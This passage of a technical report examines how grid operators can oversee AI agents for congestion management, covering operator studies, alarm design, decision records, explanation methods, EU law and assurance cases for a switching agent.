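Operators must have the authority to refuse the AI system's recommendations in practice as well as in their job description. Suppose an operator rejects a free switching action and orders an hour of redispatch for €5,600 instead. If the company requires a written justification only for refusals, operators will learn to accept the system's recommendations. It could instead review a random sample of both acceptances and refusals.

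The table applies the four conditions to both cases at each level of authority.

| Level of authority | Case A: transmission switching and redispatch | Case B: distribution flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | All four conditions can hold a day ahead, if the operator has a second source to compare with. Minutes after a fault, there is too little time. | An operator can judge a plan for the next evening, such as one power limit per transformer. |
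| Act after confirmation | This works while the last time to decide is well ahead. Close to it, a slow answer blocks good actions too. | One approval can cover a district, but nobody can judge thousands of separate adjustments. |
| Act unless vetoed | Two minutes are enough to stop a plain mistake but not to simulate an alternative. | A veto is useful for changes announced hours ahead, such as a lower limit on a cold evening. |
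| Act alone | The operator can only notice that the agent is failing and stop it, which takes an alarm that doesn't depend on the agent. | The operator watches transformer loads on separate meters and can return all devices to their stored limits. |

In case B, the company should assign people to supervise the total load on each transformer. An operator can easily see when that load hasn't fallen, but couldn't schedule 1,000 chargers better than a computer can.

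### Three small studies of operators

Three studies have examined how grid operators work with such tools, and they involve fewer than 20 people between them.

The largest study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), covers everyone who uses GridOptions, all eight of TenneT's senior operators. Each operator did 11 small tasks with the tool. Nobody failed a task, although four operators asked questions or needed help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 69. Only three operators went on to freer tasks and rated the tool's usability (92) and the workload (zero). The researchers had chosen two of these three for their excellent results in the first round.

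The operators could clearly navigate the tool. The test did not include a bad recommendation, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unknown whether the operators would notice one. They sometimes skipped the last screen, which shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew what the actions were. Skipping it was harmless in the test, but a wrong switching action would be easiest to see on that screen.

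Wenskovitch and colleagues came closer to testing judgement, but with only one participant. Over three part-day sessions in a replica control room, the participant solved each of seven problems with and without ACAT, an early prototype that recommends remedies for violations of the N-1 criterion. The participant was slower with ACAT on four problems. On one of the other three, the participant already remembered the answer, so the faster time can't be attributed to ACAT.

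In five of the seven scenarios, the participant trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure. This was reasonable, because ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, and the participant solved every problem without doing so. ACAT also identified places by number, whereas operators know substations by name. Yet in two scenarios the participant made smaller changes to the grid with ACAT's help, and trust still did not rise. In the hardest scenario, the ordinary simulation software failed to find a solution, which left only the procedures and ACAT. An operator may therefore lose the simulation as an independent source when it is most needed.

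In the third study, Koster and colleagues used two sessions in TenneT's control room to design ways for operators and software to work together. In their real-time design, the operator first limits the search, for example to one region and less than five minutes of computing, and then chooses among the results. For the hours ahead, the operator can fix the layout of one substation, request a new search around it, and have the software raise an alert when the plan stops working. This lets the operator's knowledge guide the search as well as the final decision. The idea is promising, but no operator has tested the interface. Koster's thesis reports a review by two experts, one of whom would have preferred the search to run automatically once someone had set its parameters.

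### Can the agent warn the operator in time?

An operator can't watch every decision closely, so it would help if the agent flagged the ones that need attention. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent send an alarm when it has low confidence in its own actions. They built this into the 2021 round of RTE's competition, which attracted 100 participants and tested agents on 24 simulated weeks.

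To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget". Each alarm costs one unit, the budget refills at 1.5 units a day, and it can never exceed three. An agent can therefore send three alarms in quick succession but only about ten a week in the long run. An alarm counts as relevant if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid fails. Later than that, an operator has no time to study the problem, and earlier alarms are not selective enough. If the agent sends a relevant alarm *m* minutes before the failure, it scores

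100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the alarm names the right one of three areas and 0.67 if it doesn't. An alarm 35 minutes ahead in the right area earns the full 100 points, and one 20 minutes ahead earns 40. A failure without a relevant alarm costs 200 points, and a week without a failure earns 100. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and operating costs made up the rest.

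The alarm score is a weaker measure of warnings than its name suggests. An agent that survived 90% of its weeks and never sent an alarm would still average 70 out of 100 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70). A system operator should instead ask for the share of failures that came with a timely warning. For comparison, 1.5 alarms a day sent at random, each covering a 50-minute window, would cover 75 minutes of the day and so precede about 5% of failures.

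There is little public evidence that such warnings come in time. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), none of the winning teams appears to have published a paper on its method. The second-placed team combined fixed rules with a neural network to decide when to send an alarm. The competition had no human operators, so it could not test whether 35 minutes' notice would have helped them save the grid.

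These warnings are likely to miss two kinds of failure. No agent can give 35 minutes' notice that lightning will strike a line, so the method suits a slow build-up, such as evening demand, better than the minutes after a fault. And an agent whose data records a switch's position incorrectly may be confident because everything in that data looks normal. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list measures of uncertainty and reliability among the things that AI tools for the grid still need.

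### The 2003 blackout: operators without alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, published in 2004 by the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how operators in Ohio lost their main source of warnings without knowing it.

Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working. Its operators relied on alarms to learn of important changes, so when none came, the grid appeared normal to them. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and tripped, although each was carrying less than its rated load. A neighbouring company had telephoned earlier about a brief trip on one of those lines, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it. Support engineers knew that the computers had failed, but they restarted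 them without checking with the control room whether the alarms were working again.

The regional coordinator should have provided a second view, but an analyst had switched off the automatic runs of its state-estimation software to fix a fault and then forgotten to switch them back on. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another major line tripped at 16:05 could have prevented the wider collapse.

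FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut demand, and they had an hour to use it between the first of the three trips and the one that set off the collapse. But they lacked information, and did not know that their alarms had failed. An operator supervising an agent in case A could end up in the same position if the agent stopped unnoticed.

Every few minutes, a test would send a clearly marked artificial overload all the way from the measurement input to the operator's screen, with no connection to the switches. A separate device would sound an alarm if the overload did not appear. A signal that the agent's computer is running would not be enough, because a program can stall while its computer keeps running, as the alarm program at FirstEnergy did before its server failed.

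### Must a person confirm every action?

Researchers at RTE have argued that operators must stay in charge. In their paper on an AI assistant, Marot and colleagues say that only people can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanations that such a critical system needs. Mussi and colleagues also want humans to keep supervising final decisions. People also know things that no grid model contains. Koster notes that even routine switching requires coordination with staff on site, because it can endanger anyone working nearby.

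Critics of this view expect operators to stop examining proposals after approving hundreds of sound ones, which would make confirmation a formality. The three operator studies did not measure this, so the best evidence comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered, while students with a mostly reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to report them. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments were in view.

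Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about half of the automation's failures. Those who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, even though other instruments showed no fire.

The grid evidence so far suggests the opposite. The participant in the ACAT pilot distrusted the tool, and operators at Swissgrid hardly used theirs until it became fully automatic. Both findings may be right at different stages of use, since people tend to doubt a new tool with visible faults and may check it less once it has been right for a year. If so, trials in the first few weeks would overstate how carefully operators will check the tool later.

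Confirmation can also be too slow. RTE's NAZA controllers cut wind and solar output within seconds, and asking an operator first would defeat their purpose. In the three-line example, a company that leaves 240 MW on the lines can't wait for an operator to confirm its response to a fault, because the operator may be busy with another line.

The case for having an operator confirm the agent's actions is strongest a day or several hours ahead, when the operator can run a separate study and still choose something else. In the minutes after a fault, the evidence favours letting the agent choose from a short list of responses that operators have already examined and approved, with a runtime check on each. A person still decides what the agent may do, but does so in advance, when there is time to think.

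### Keeping operators in practice

An automatic agent leaves operators with fewer problems, most of them difficult. Suppose eight senior operators handle 200 congestion events a year, or 25 each. If an agent takes over 90% of these, each operator handles only two or three a year. Marot and colleagues consider over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. They base this on earlier work on automation, not on measurements from grids.

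In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured skill loss by having 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. Pilots who had kept following the flight mentally while the automation flew tended to do better.

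A congestion operator's job is almost entirely that kind of thinking, so pressing a confirmation button is unlikely to preserve the skill. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. On a calm day, for example, operators could work out their own remedy before seeing the agent's. This would keep them in practice and provide a new comparison between their remedies and the agent's.

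### What Article 14 requires, and how to test it

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it does not require a person to confirm each action. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Two people must verify a result only for certain biometric systems.

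The article lists what the people in charge must be able to do. Each item can become an exercise in a training simulator.

| The person in charge must be able to | Possible test for case A |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Freeze the agent without an alarm and time how long the operator takes to notice |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operator accepts |
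| Interpret the output correctly | Ask the operator to predict the effect of a proposed action, then simulate it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Have the operator refuse one action and undo another within the time limit |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press stop halfway through a switching sequence and check the result against the N-1 criterion |

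Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles explicitly cover skill and authority but do not mention time to judge or an independent source of information. A company could therefore train and authorise its operators and give them a stop button, but leave them only two minutes to decide and a single screen of information. It is debatable whether that counts as effective oversight. Mussi and colleagues call it an open question how far people can provide the oversight that regulations increasingly require.

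The test with wrong recommendations measures this most directly. Airport security uses the same idea when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. For case A, the wrong recommendations should come from the hazard analysis and include redispatch in the wrong direction, a coupler operation that violates the N-1 criterion without overloading anything, and a proposal based on a false switch position. Some exercises should require an action that the agent fails to propose.

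If operators catch 29 wrong recommendations out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If they miss one, the test needs 46 wrong recommendations to support the same conclusion. But operators who know that half the recommendations are wrong will check all of them, which they would not do on an ordinary shift. If only one in 20 is wrong, the test needs 580 recommendations to include 29 wrong ones. At five minutes each, this takes about 48 hours, or six hours for each of eight operators. A good agent would be wrong far less often than one time in 20, so operators would probably catch a smaller share of its errors in practice than in the test. The calculation also treats the operators as interchangeable, so the company should look at each person's results too.

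Testers also need to count the good recommendations that operators refuse, because an operator who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. They should repeat the exercises under a heavy workload and again after a year of use, when habits have formed. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so the company has to choose one that matches its safety claim. If the company assumes in its risk calculation that operators stop half of the dangerous actions that pass the runtime check, operators have to catch at least half of the errors in a test made up of errors the check would miss.

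## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

Some dangerous actions will get past both the runtime check and the operator, and someone will have to find out how. An engineer looking for the fault needs the inputs to every decision, including decisions to do nothing, because a missed action leaves no switch movement to investigate. After a blackout, an investigator has to fit the function's actions into a sequence of events that spans many companies. The owner of a curtailed wind farm, or a driver whose car didn't charge, usually cares about one decision and the compensation for it.

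The regulator needs to know whether the company follows the rules across all its decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a framework in which a regulatory officer assesses final decisions against established standards. With about 105,000 decisions a year, the officer would have to work from samples of the records.

### The record of one decision

In this invented example for case A, the three parallel lines from earlier carry 196 MW. The forecast for 18:00 is 215 MW, above their secure limit of 200 MW, so the agent acts in advance. The operator can veto the action.

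| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 12 November, 17:40:00.000; clock error below 1 millisecond |
| Measurements as received | Lines 1 to 3: 65, 66 and 65 MW; all other values in the attached file, two of them 40 seconds late |
| Forecast as received | 215 MW on the three lines at 18:00, issued at 17:30 |
| Grid model | Version 212, fingerprint 5e90; line 12 out for maintenance |
| Policy | Version 3.2, fingerprint 8c41; trained on scenario set 11 (days from 2021 to 2025, plus simulated storms) |
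| Software and random seed | Software archive 87; seed 40127 |
| Candidate actions and the policy's scores | Open couplers at substations 4 and 6: 0.61. Open the coupler at substation 4: 0.27. Move 20 MW of generation from plant P to plant Q: 0.09. Do nothing: 0.03 |
| Runtime check at forecast flows | Two couplers: blocked, because losing line 7 would load line 8 to 104%. One coupler: passed, highest loading 95%. Redispatch: passed, 97.5%. Do nothing: failed, 107.5% |
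| Operator | Action announced at 17:41:20; operator opened the details at 17:41:48; no veto by 17:43:20 |
| Action sent | Open the coupler at substation 4, 17:43:21; switch reported open at 17:44:02 |
| Outcome at 18:00 | Predicted flow on the three lines 190 MW, measured 193 MW; highest loading after one outage, recalculated, 96.5% |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so an investigator can confirm that an archived policy is the one that ran.

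The words "as received" matter because control-room software often corrects measurements later. If the company stores only the corrected values, the investigator sees accurate data that the agent never had. The blocked candidate matters too, because without it nobody would know that the policy's first choice was dangerous, and the company couldn't count dangerous proposals against its target of one a year.

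Decision records need little storage. In one simulated grid in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), the agent receives 1,429 values at each step and chooses from 66,918 topology actions. Storing every value and a score for every action every five minutes would take about 29 gigabytes a year, at eight bytes per value and four per score.

### Replaying the decision exactly

In an exact replay, an engineer runs the archived policy on the stored inputs and gets the same action. The engineer can then change one input at a time and see how each change affects the action.

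The stored inputs must include any information the policy carries over from earlier steps, such as past observations or the time since a switch last moved. If the policy draws its action at random according to the scores, the replay also needs the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random sequence. If other parts of the program draw from the same sequence, the seed alone is not enough to reproduce the action, so it is simplest to set and store a new seed for each decision. An agent that searches ahead until its time runs out completes fewer simulations on a busy computer, so the record should include the number completed, and the replay should stop at that number.

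Software versions matter because computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. A new software library or processor may change that order, and this can reverse the ranking of two actions with scores of 0.2700001 and 0.2700002. Developers can archive the full software environment and add a rule for near-ties, such as choosing the action with less switching.

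Before the company needs its records, it should test them by replaying a day's decisions. A day has 288 five-minute decisions, and at the earlier estimate of 0.19 seconds per N-1 check, a computer can replay one proposal for each in about a minute. If any replayed action differs from the original, something is missing from the record. Each record can also contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, and an outside party can hold the latest fingerprint, so that later tampering can be detected.

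### What investigators could reconstruct after the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. Although congestion was not the cause, the investigation is still a useful test of grid records, because the expert panel ENTSO-E set up had to combine data from many companies.

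ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reconstructs the main sequence of events to the second. Spain lost 355 MW of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces at 12:33:17. Two seconds later, the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for reasons the investigating panel could not determine. According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), some plant owners said they had no fault recordings. The panel also struggled to establish the exact order of events because some companies' clocks did not agree closely enough. In ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April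 2025* (2025), the recorded trips in the third group add up to about 930 MW, but the change in frequency implies a loss of more than 1,100 MW, so at least 170 MW is missing from the trip records.

Collecting data on the blackout in Spain and Portugal took longer than expected. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that it took five months and about 150 formal requests, and that some third parties did not consent to sending data. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), data from the Portuguese and French transmission operators arrived in good time, but third-party data in Spain was harder to obtain. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* puts the total collected at more than 300 gigabytes, so the gaps came from who kept which records and who would share them.

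The panel recommended saving a snapshot of the shared European grid model right after a major event, setting up a permanent framework for sharing data, and running drills to make sure companies can deliver forensic data within 24 hours. The same measures would help in case A, where a two-second error in an agent's clock could make it look as if the agent switched before a line tripped, when it actually switched after. In case B, a central log shows the controller's orders, but only a record in each charger shows whether the charger carried them out.

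The Czech incident of 4 July 2025 was closer to a congestion problem. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a broken wire that tripped a 400 kV line. A couple of minutes later, generation fell unexpectedly and overloads grew. If an AI agent had been in charge, investigators would need to know which generation figures it had received in those minutes.

### What happened, why, and whether it was allowed

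A complete record and a replay show what the function did, but not why the policy selected one action over another or whether the company was entitled to take that action.

Suppose the agent repeatedly orders plant P to reduce its output, and the owner complains. The engineers find that the agent chooses P because P was available in most of the training scenarios. The explanation may be correct, but it doesn't justify the choice, because availability in training is not one of the objective criteria that the Electricity Regulation requires.

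The company could still justify the order without knowing why the policy gave it, by simulating the alternatives available at the time and showing that reducing P was the cheapest action that passed the N-1 check. TenneT's GridOptions tool already presents options in a similar way. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as giving evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

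This justification is more convincing if the company actually used the written rule to make the decision. In the design described earlier, a neural network proposes a shortlist and a conventional program chooses from it. If that program always takes the cheapest safe action, the company can state its criterion in one sentence. The company would still have to show that the neural network doesn't keep leaving certain plants off the shortlist.

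### How far explanation methods help

Among methods that treat the policy as a black box, *SHAP* is the most common in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes an application to emergency control of a power system. SHAP starts from the difference between an action's score in the current situation and its average score, and divides that difference among the *n* inputs. The share of input *i* is

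φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have values from other situations. With 1,429 inputs, there are far too many sets to calculate *v*(*S*) for each one, so programs use a sample of the sets.

SHAP values are easy to misread. Suppose two meters measure the same line, and the policy opens a coupler if either reads above 95%. When both do, SHAP gives each reading half the credit. A normal value on one meter would have changed nothing, but a reader might conclude from the equal split that it would have halved the score. SHAP can also combine values that could never occur together on a real grid, and the policy's response to them may be meaningless. The survey describes a variant, Causal SHAP, that accounts for how the inputs depend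 on one another.

Another approach is to train a simple model to copy the policy. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy a switching agent on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. The copy could perform at least as well as the original while relying on different inputs, so it may choose the same action for different reasons.

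The company could avoid this problem by running the tree instead of the network. The sequence of questions leading to each decision would then explain it exactly, provided the tree was small enough to read. This is promising, but simple controllers already do well on a grid of that size, and the result may not hold on a larger one.

Counterfactuals show only what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. The survey covers methods that train a second network to generate such situations. On a grid, engineers can instead change the demand in the simulator, recalculate the flows and replay the policy. They might find that the agent would have left the coupler closed at a forecast of 205 MW. Anyone with the archived policy can confirm this, and the situation is physically possible.

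Language models can make explanations easier to read without making them more accurate. *XRL-LLM* combines SHAP values with a language model to explain voltage control on distribution grids. If the SHAP values are misleading, the explanation will be too, however fluent it is. Work on explaining congestion decisions is at an early stage. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) lists congestion management and redispatch as future applications of its framework.

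For now, these explanation methods can help an engineer look for faults, such as a policy's heavy reliance on one unreliable meter, but they are weak evidence in a dispute about why the policy made a particular choice. A company could test them by training a policy with a known flaw and checking whether engineers who see only the explanations can find it.

### What the law requires companies to record

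If the AI Act classifies the function as high-risk, these duties apply:

| Article | Who | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system enters service and keep it up to date, including the design, training data and tests | 10 years, under Article 18 |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging of events that help identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use | The system's lifetime, for the ability to log |
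| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control | Six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. A grid company could probably comply without storing the random seed or the candidate actions its system rejected, and would then be unable to replay a decision. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, given that the expert panel on the Iberian blackout published its final report almost 11 months after the event.

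Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation, so automatic retraining has to stop immediately after such an incident.

The EU AI Act does little to help the owner of a curtailed plant. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes AI used in critical infrastructure.

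Electricity law is more useful to the owner. Regulation (EU) No 543/2013 requires transmission operators to publish each redispatch measure, along with the grid elements concerned, the reason and the capacity affected. Under Article 13 of the Electricity Regulation, transmission and distribution operators must report to their regulator at least once a year on the reasons for redispatch, the volumes and the types of plant. Operators must normally compensate plants that they redispatch outside the market, partly on the basis of lost revenue. Suppose a wind farm expected to produce 50 MW for an hour but was ordered to stay at 30 MW, and the wind would have allowed only 44 MW. The farm lost 14 MWh rather than the 20 MWh implied by its expected output, so the record needs the wind measurements as well as the order.

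These redispatch rules don't cover switching, so the cheapest actions in case A may leave the smallest public record.

### New York's inquiry into utilities' AI

New York's Public Service Commission has so far only opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI and has no findings yet. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit. The commission's order of 17 September 2026 gives electricity, gas and water utilities until 16 November to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must then file reports twice a year, which the commission will use to decide what further regulation is needed.

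According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission is concerned about configuration errors, cyberattacks, false output and a lack of transparency. The uses reported so far include inspections, outage prediction and customer service, but not automatic congestion management. An inventory would show the regulator where to look but would not contain the records needed to reconstruct a decision. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked for a similar review in that state, which would include the level of human oversight of each system.

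### Showing that the same customers are not always limited

In case B, the overall pattern may be unfair even if each decision is defensible. A simple measure is the share of all withheld energy that comes from the most affected tenth of customers, which is 10% if everyone gives up the same amount.

Suppose 100 households with chargers share a transformer, and on each of 40 winter evenings the controller limits 20 of them by the same amount, making 800 limitations. If it chose households by lottery, the ten most affected would receive about 16% of the total by chance. If it instead limited the same 20 households on 30 of the evenings and rotated fairly on the other ten, those 20 would each be limited 32 times and everyone else twice. The ten most affected would then receive 40% of the total, far more than chance would explain.

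There could be an electrical reason. If the overload was on a cable that supplies only those 20 households, limiting anyone else would not have helped. The company should therefore compare only customers who could have given the same relief. The burden is equal among the 20, and the remedy is to strengthen the cable or pay them more. If the overload was on the transformer that all 100 share, the company cannot use this justification.

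To make this comparison, the company must record which households were available each evening, including those it didn't limit. It must also record how much relief each could have given and how much energy it withheld from each. It should divide each household's total by the number of evenings its car was plugged in, since the company has fewer chances to limit a car that is rarely at home. Keeping logs for only six months would prevent the company from comparing winters and a French renewable producer from checking its curtailment against the annual 5% limit. But charging records reveal when people are at home, so the company should replace names with codes and restrict access.

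### When several parties contributed to a failure

Suppose a vendor's policy proposes opening a coupler. The system operator's runtime check approves it because the grid model wrongly shows a line as connected. Another line then trips, and a factory loses power.

Suppose a factory loses power because an AI policy proposed an unsafe action and the safety check, which relied on an incorrect grid model, let it through. Engineers can replay the decision with one fault removed at a time. If they correct the grid model, the policy still proposes the action but the check blocks it. If they leave the model wrong but substitute a safe proposal, the factory keeps its supply. Each fault was therefore necessary for the outage. The replays can't show that the vendor was, say, 40% responsible, because removing either fault prevents all of the damage.

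The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures people or damages their private property, they can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor could therefore lose a case it might have won with better records. The directive does not cover the factory's lost production, which is left to contracts and national law. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

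The purchase contract should therefore specify who keeps the grid model up to date and how quickly they must correct errors. It should also give investigators the right to run the archived policy, perhaps on the vendor's computers if its weights are a trade secret. Agreeing on access in advance would avoid the kind of negotiation that delayed the Iberian investigation. A system operator that substantially modifies a vendor's product outside the vendor's control can become liable as its manufacturer. If the operator retrained the policy, the policy's fingerprint therefore helps establish liability by showing whether the vendor's weights or the operator's were running when the factory lost power.

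## Making the assurance case and handing over authority in stages

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To decide whether a company may let an agent act, someone has to combine the test results, catch rates and decision records into such an argument and look for its gaps. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defence have long written assurance cases, which they usually call "safety cases".

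### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The case starts with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests claiming that the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope and throughout its lifecycle. Engineers split this into sub-claims until a test report or similar evidence can support each one directly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the remaining parts as arguments, which explain why the evidence supports a claim, side claims, which supply assumptions or further justification, and defeaters, which are doubts that challenge any of these.

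One claim for case A is that the runtime check stops at least 99% of dangerous actions. The evidence is a test in which it blocked 300 planted actions in a row. The argument is that a check that missed more than 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking all 300. The side claim is that the planted actions resemble the dangerous actions the policy will propose in operation. A defeater is that the policy and the check may receive the same false data.

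Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how much damage this can do. On a simulated distribution feeder with 26 solar plants, an attacker falsified the plants' data. A check that relied on the same estimate of the grid approved 95% of the requests that would have pushed the voltage above its limit. Xia's alternative takes a smart-meter reading that the attacker can't alter and tests whether

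measured value + predicted change ≤ limit + tolerance

When the check tested the meter readings directly, it approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests, but also rejected 22% of the safe ones, all within 1% of the limit. Feeding the same readings into the grid estimate helped much less. With both methods set to reject equally many safe requests, the check approved 32% of unsafe ones when it used the estimate, compared with 8% when it tested the readings directly. These figures are for voltage and a skilled attacker, so they don't predict how often a faulty switch signal would mislead a check in case A. But they show that an independent measurement can lose much of its value when blended with the data it should be testing.

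*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with a defeater. The company can defeat it, here by giving the check its own line measurements. It can mitigate it, perhaps by letting the agent act only when all measurements are available. Or it can accept what remains as a residual doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that engineers actively search for defeaters, to counter their tendency to seek support for what they already believe.

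Some engineers measure confidence in an assurance case by counting the defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this method and the criticisms of it. If 11 of 12 defeaters are resolved but the remaining one is shared false data, the agent should not act alone.

### Published methods, and how far the power sector has got

The University of York's AMLAS method is the main guide to machine learning in safety cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines template arguments with a process that generates the evidence during development. The process has six stages, covering scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian.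 The process requires 34 pieces of evidence, which gives an idea of how much work a single learned component takes.

AMLAS would supply the part of the assurance case about the policy, but the argument also has to cover the check, the fallback and the people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) takes this whole-system approach. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template that suits case A well because it pairs a learned component with a separate safety monitor.

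*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that good test statistics can also be too favourable if they ignore time spent outside the tested conditions. For illustration, if the grid is outside the operating envelope for 50 hours a year and a monitor misses 10% of those hours, the agent works outside its envelope for five hours a year. If it makes one dangerous proposal per ten hours there, it will average half a dangerous proposal a year. That is half its limit of one a year, and no test inside the envelope would reveal it.

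There appears to be no published assurance case for a learned congestion agent. Grid companies also have little experience using machine learning to run the grid. In a survey reported in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), 48% of respondents used machine learning for forecasting, but only 6% used it for operations processes and 5% for unplanned emergencies.

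The closest power-sector work describes a process for introducing AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik* (Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German engineering association VDE, proposes four steps: requirements, development, testing and operation. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues, 2026) uses three stages, with criteria that allow or prohibit each transition. Both use the example of software that proposes settings for protection relays. In the VDE version, experts agree on a set of simulations in advance and every proposed setting must pass them, so how the software found the setting hardly matters. An N-1 simulation can test a switching action in the same way, but engineers can check relay settings offline, while after a fault in case A they have only minutes.

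### An assurance case for case A

The earlier specification gave the agent nine substations and let the operator veto its actions. A company that wants the agent to act alone in ten substations could make this top claim: in the listed conditions, the agent may switch couplers in these ten substations and order up to 40 MW of redispatch without confirmation, and its decisions will cause less than one loss of supply in 100 years. The claim depends on six sub-claims.

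| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Doubt that would defeat it | Does the evidence exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system notices when the grid leaves the listed conditions | Tests of the monitor on past and simulated departures | Every reading is in range, but the combination is new | Partly: range checks exist, but a proven monitor for unfamiliar combinations does not |
| The policy makes at most one dangerous proposal a year | Unseen simulated scenarios, then three clean years on live data | The failures cluster in storms, or the version has changed | Partly: simulators exist, but no published three-year record |
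| The runtime check stops 99 of 100 dangerous actions | 300 planted actions, some with false data | The check shares the policy's data | Partly: N-1 simulators exist, but independent inputs need local work |
| The fallback covers missed and late actions | Timed drills with real switches and power stations | A plant or a colleague responds more slowly than planned | Partly: redispatch tools exist, but not drills with an agent |
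| Neighbouring agents don't undo its work | Joint simulations with neighbouring operators | A neighbour retrains its agent | No public example |
| People can take back control in time | Unannounced shutdown exercises | Operators are out of practice | Partly: training simulators exist, but no results for an autonomous agent |

Existing test tools can supply some of this. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, AI4REALNET has defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios, along with programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. A well-funded company could probably complete the planted-action tests and the drills within a year, but more money would not shorten the three clean years required with one version.

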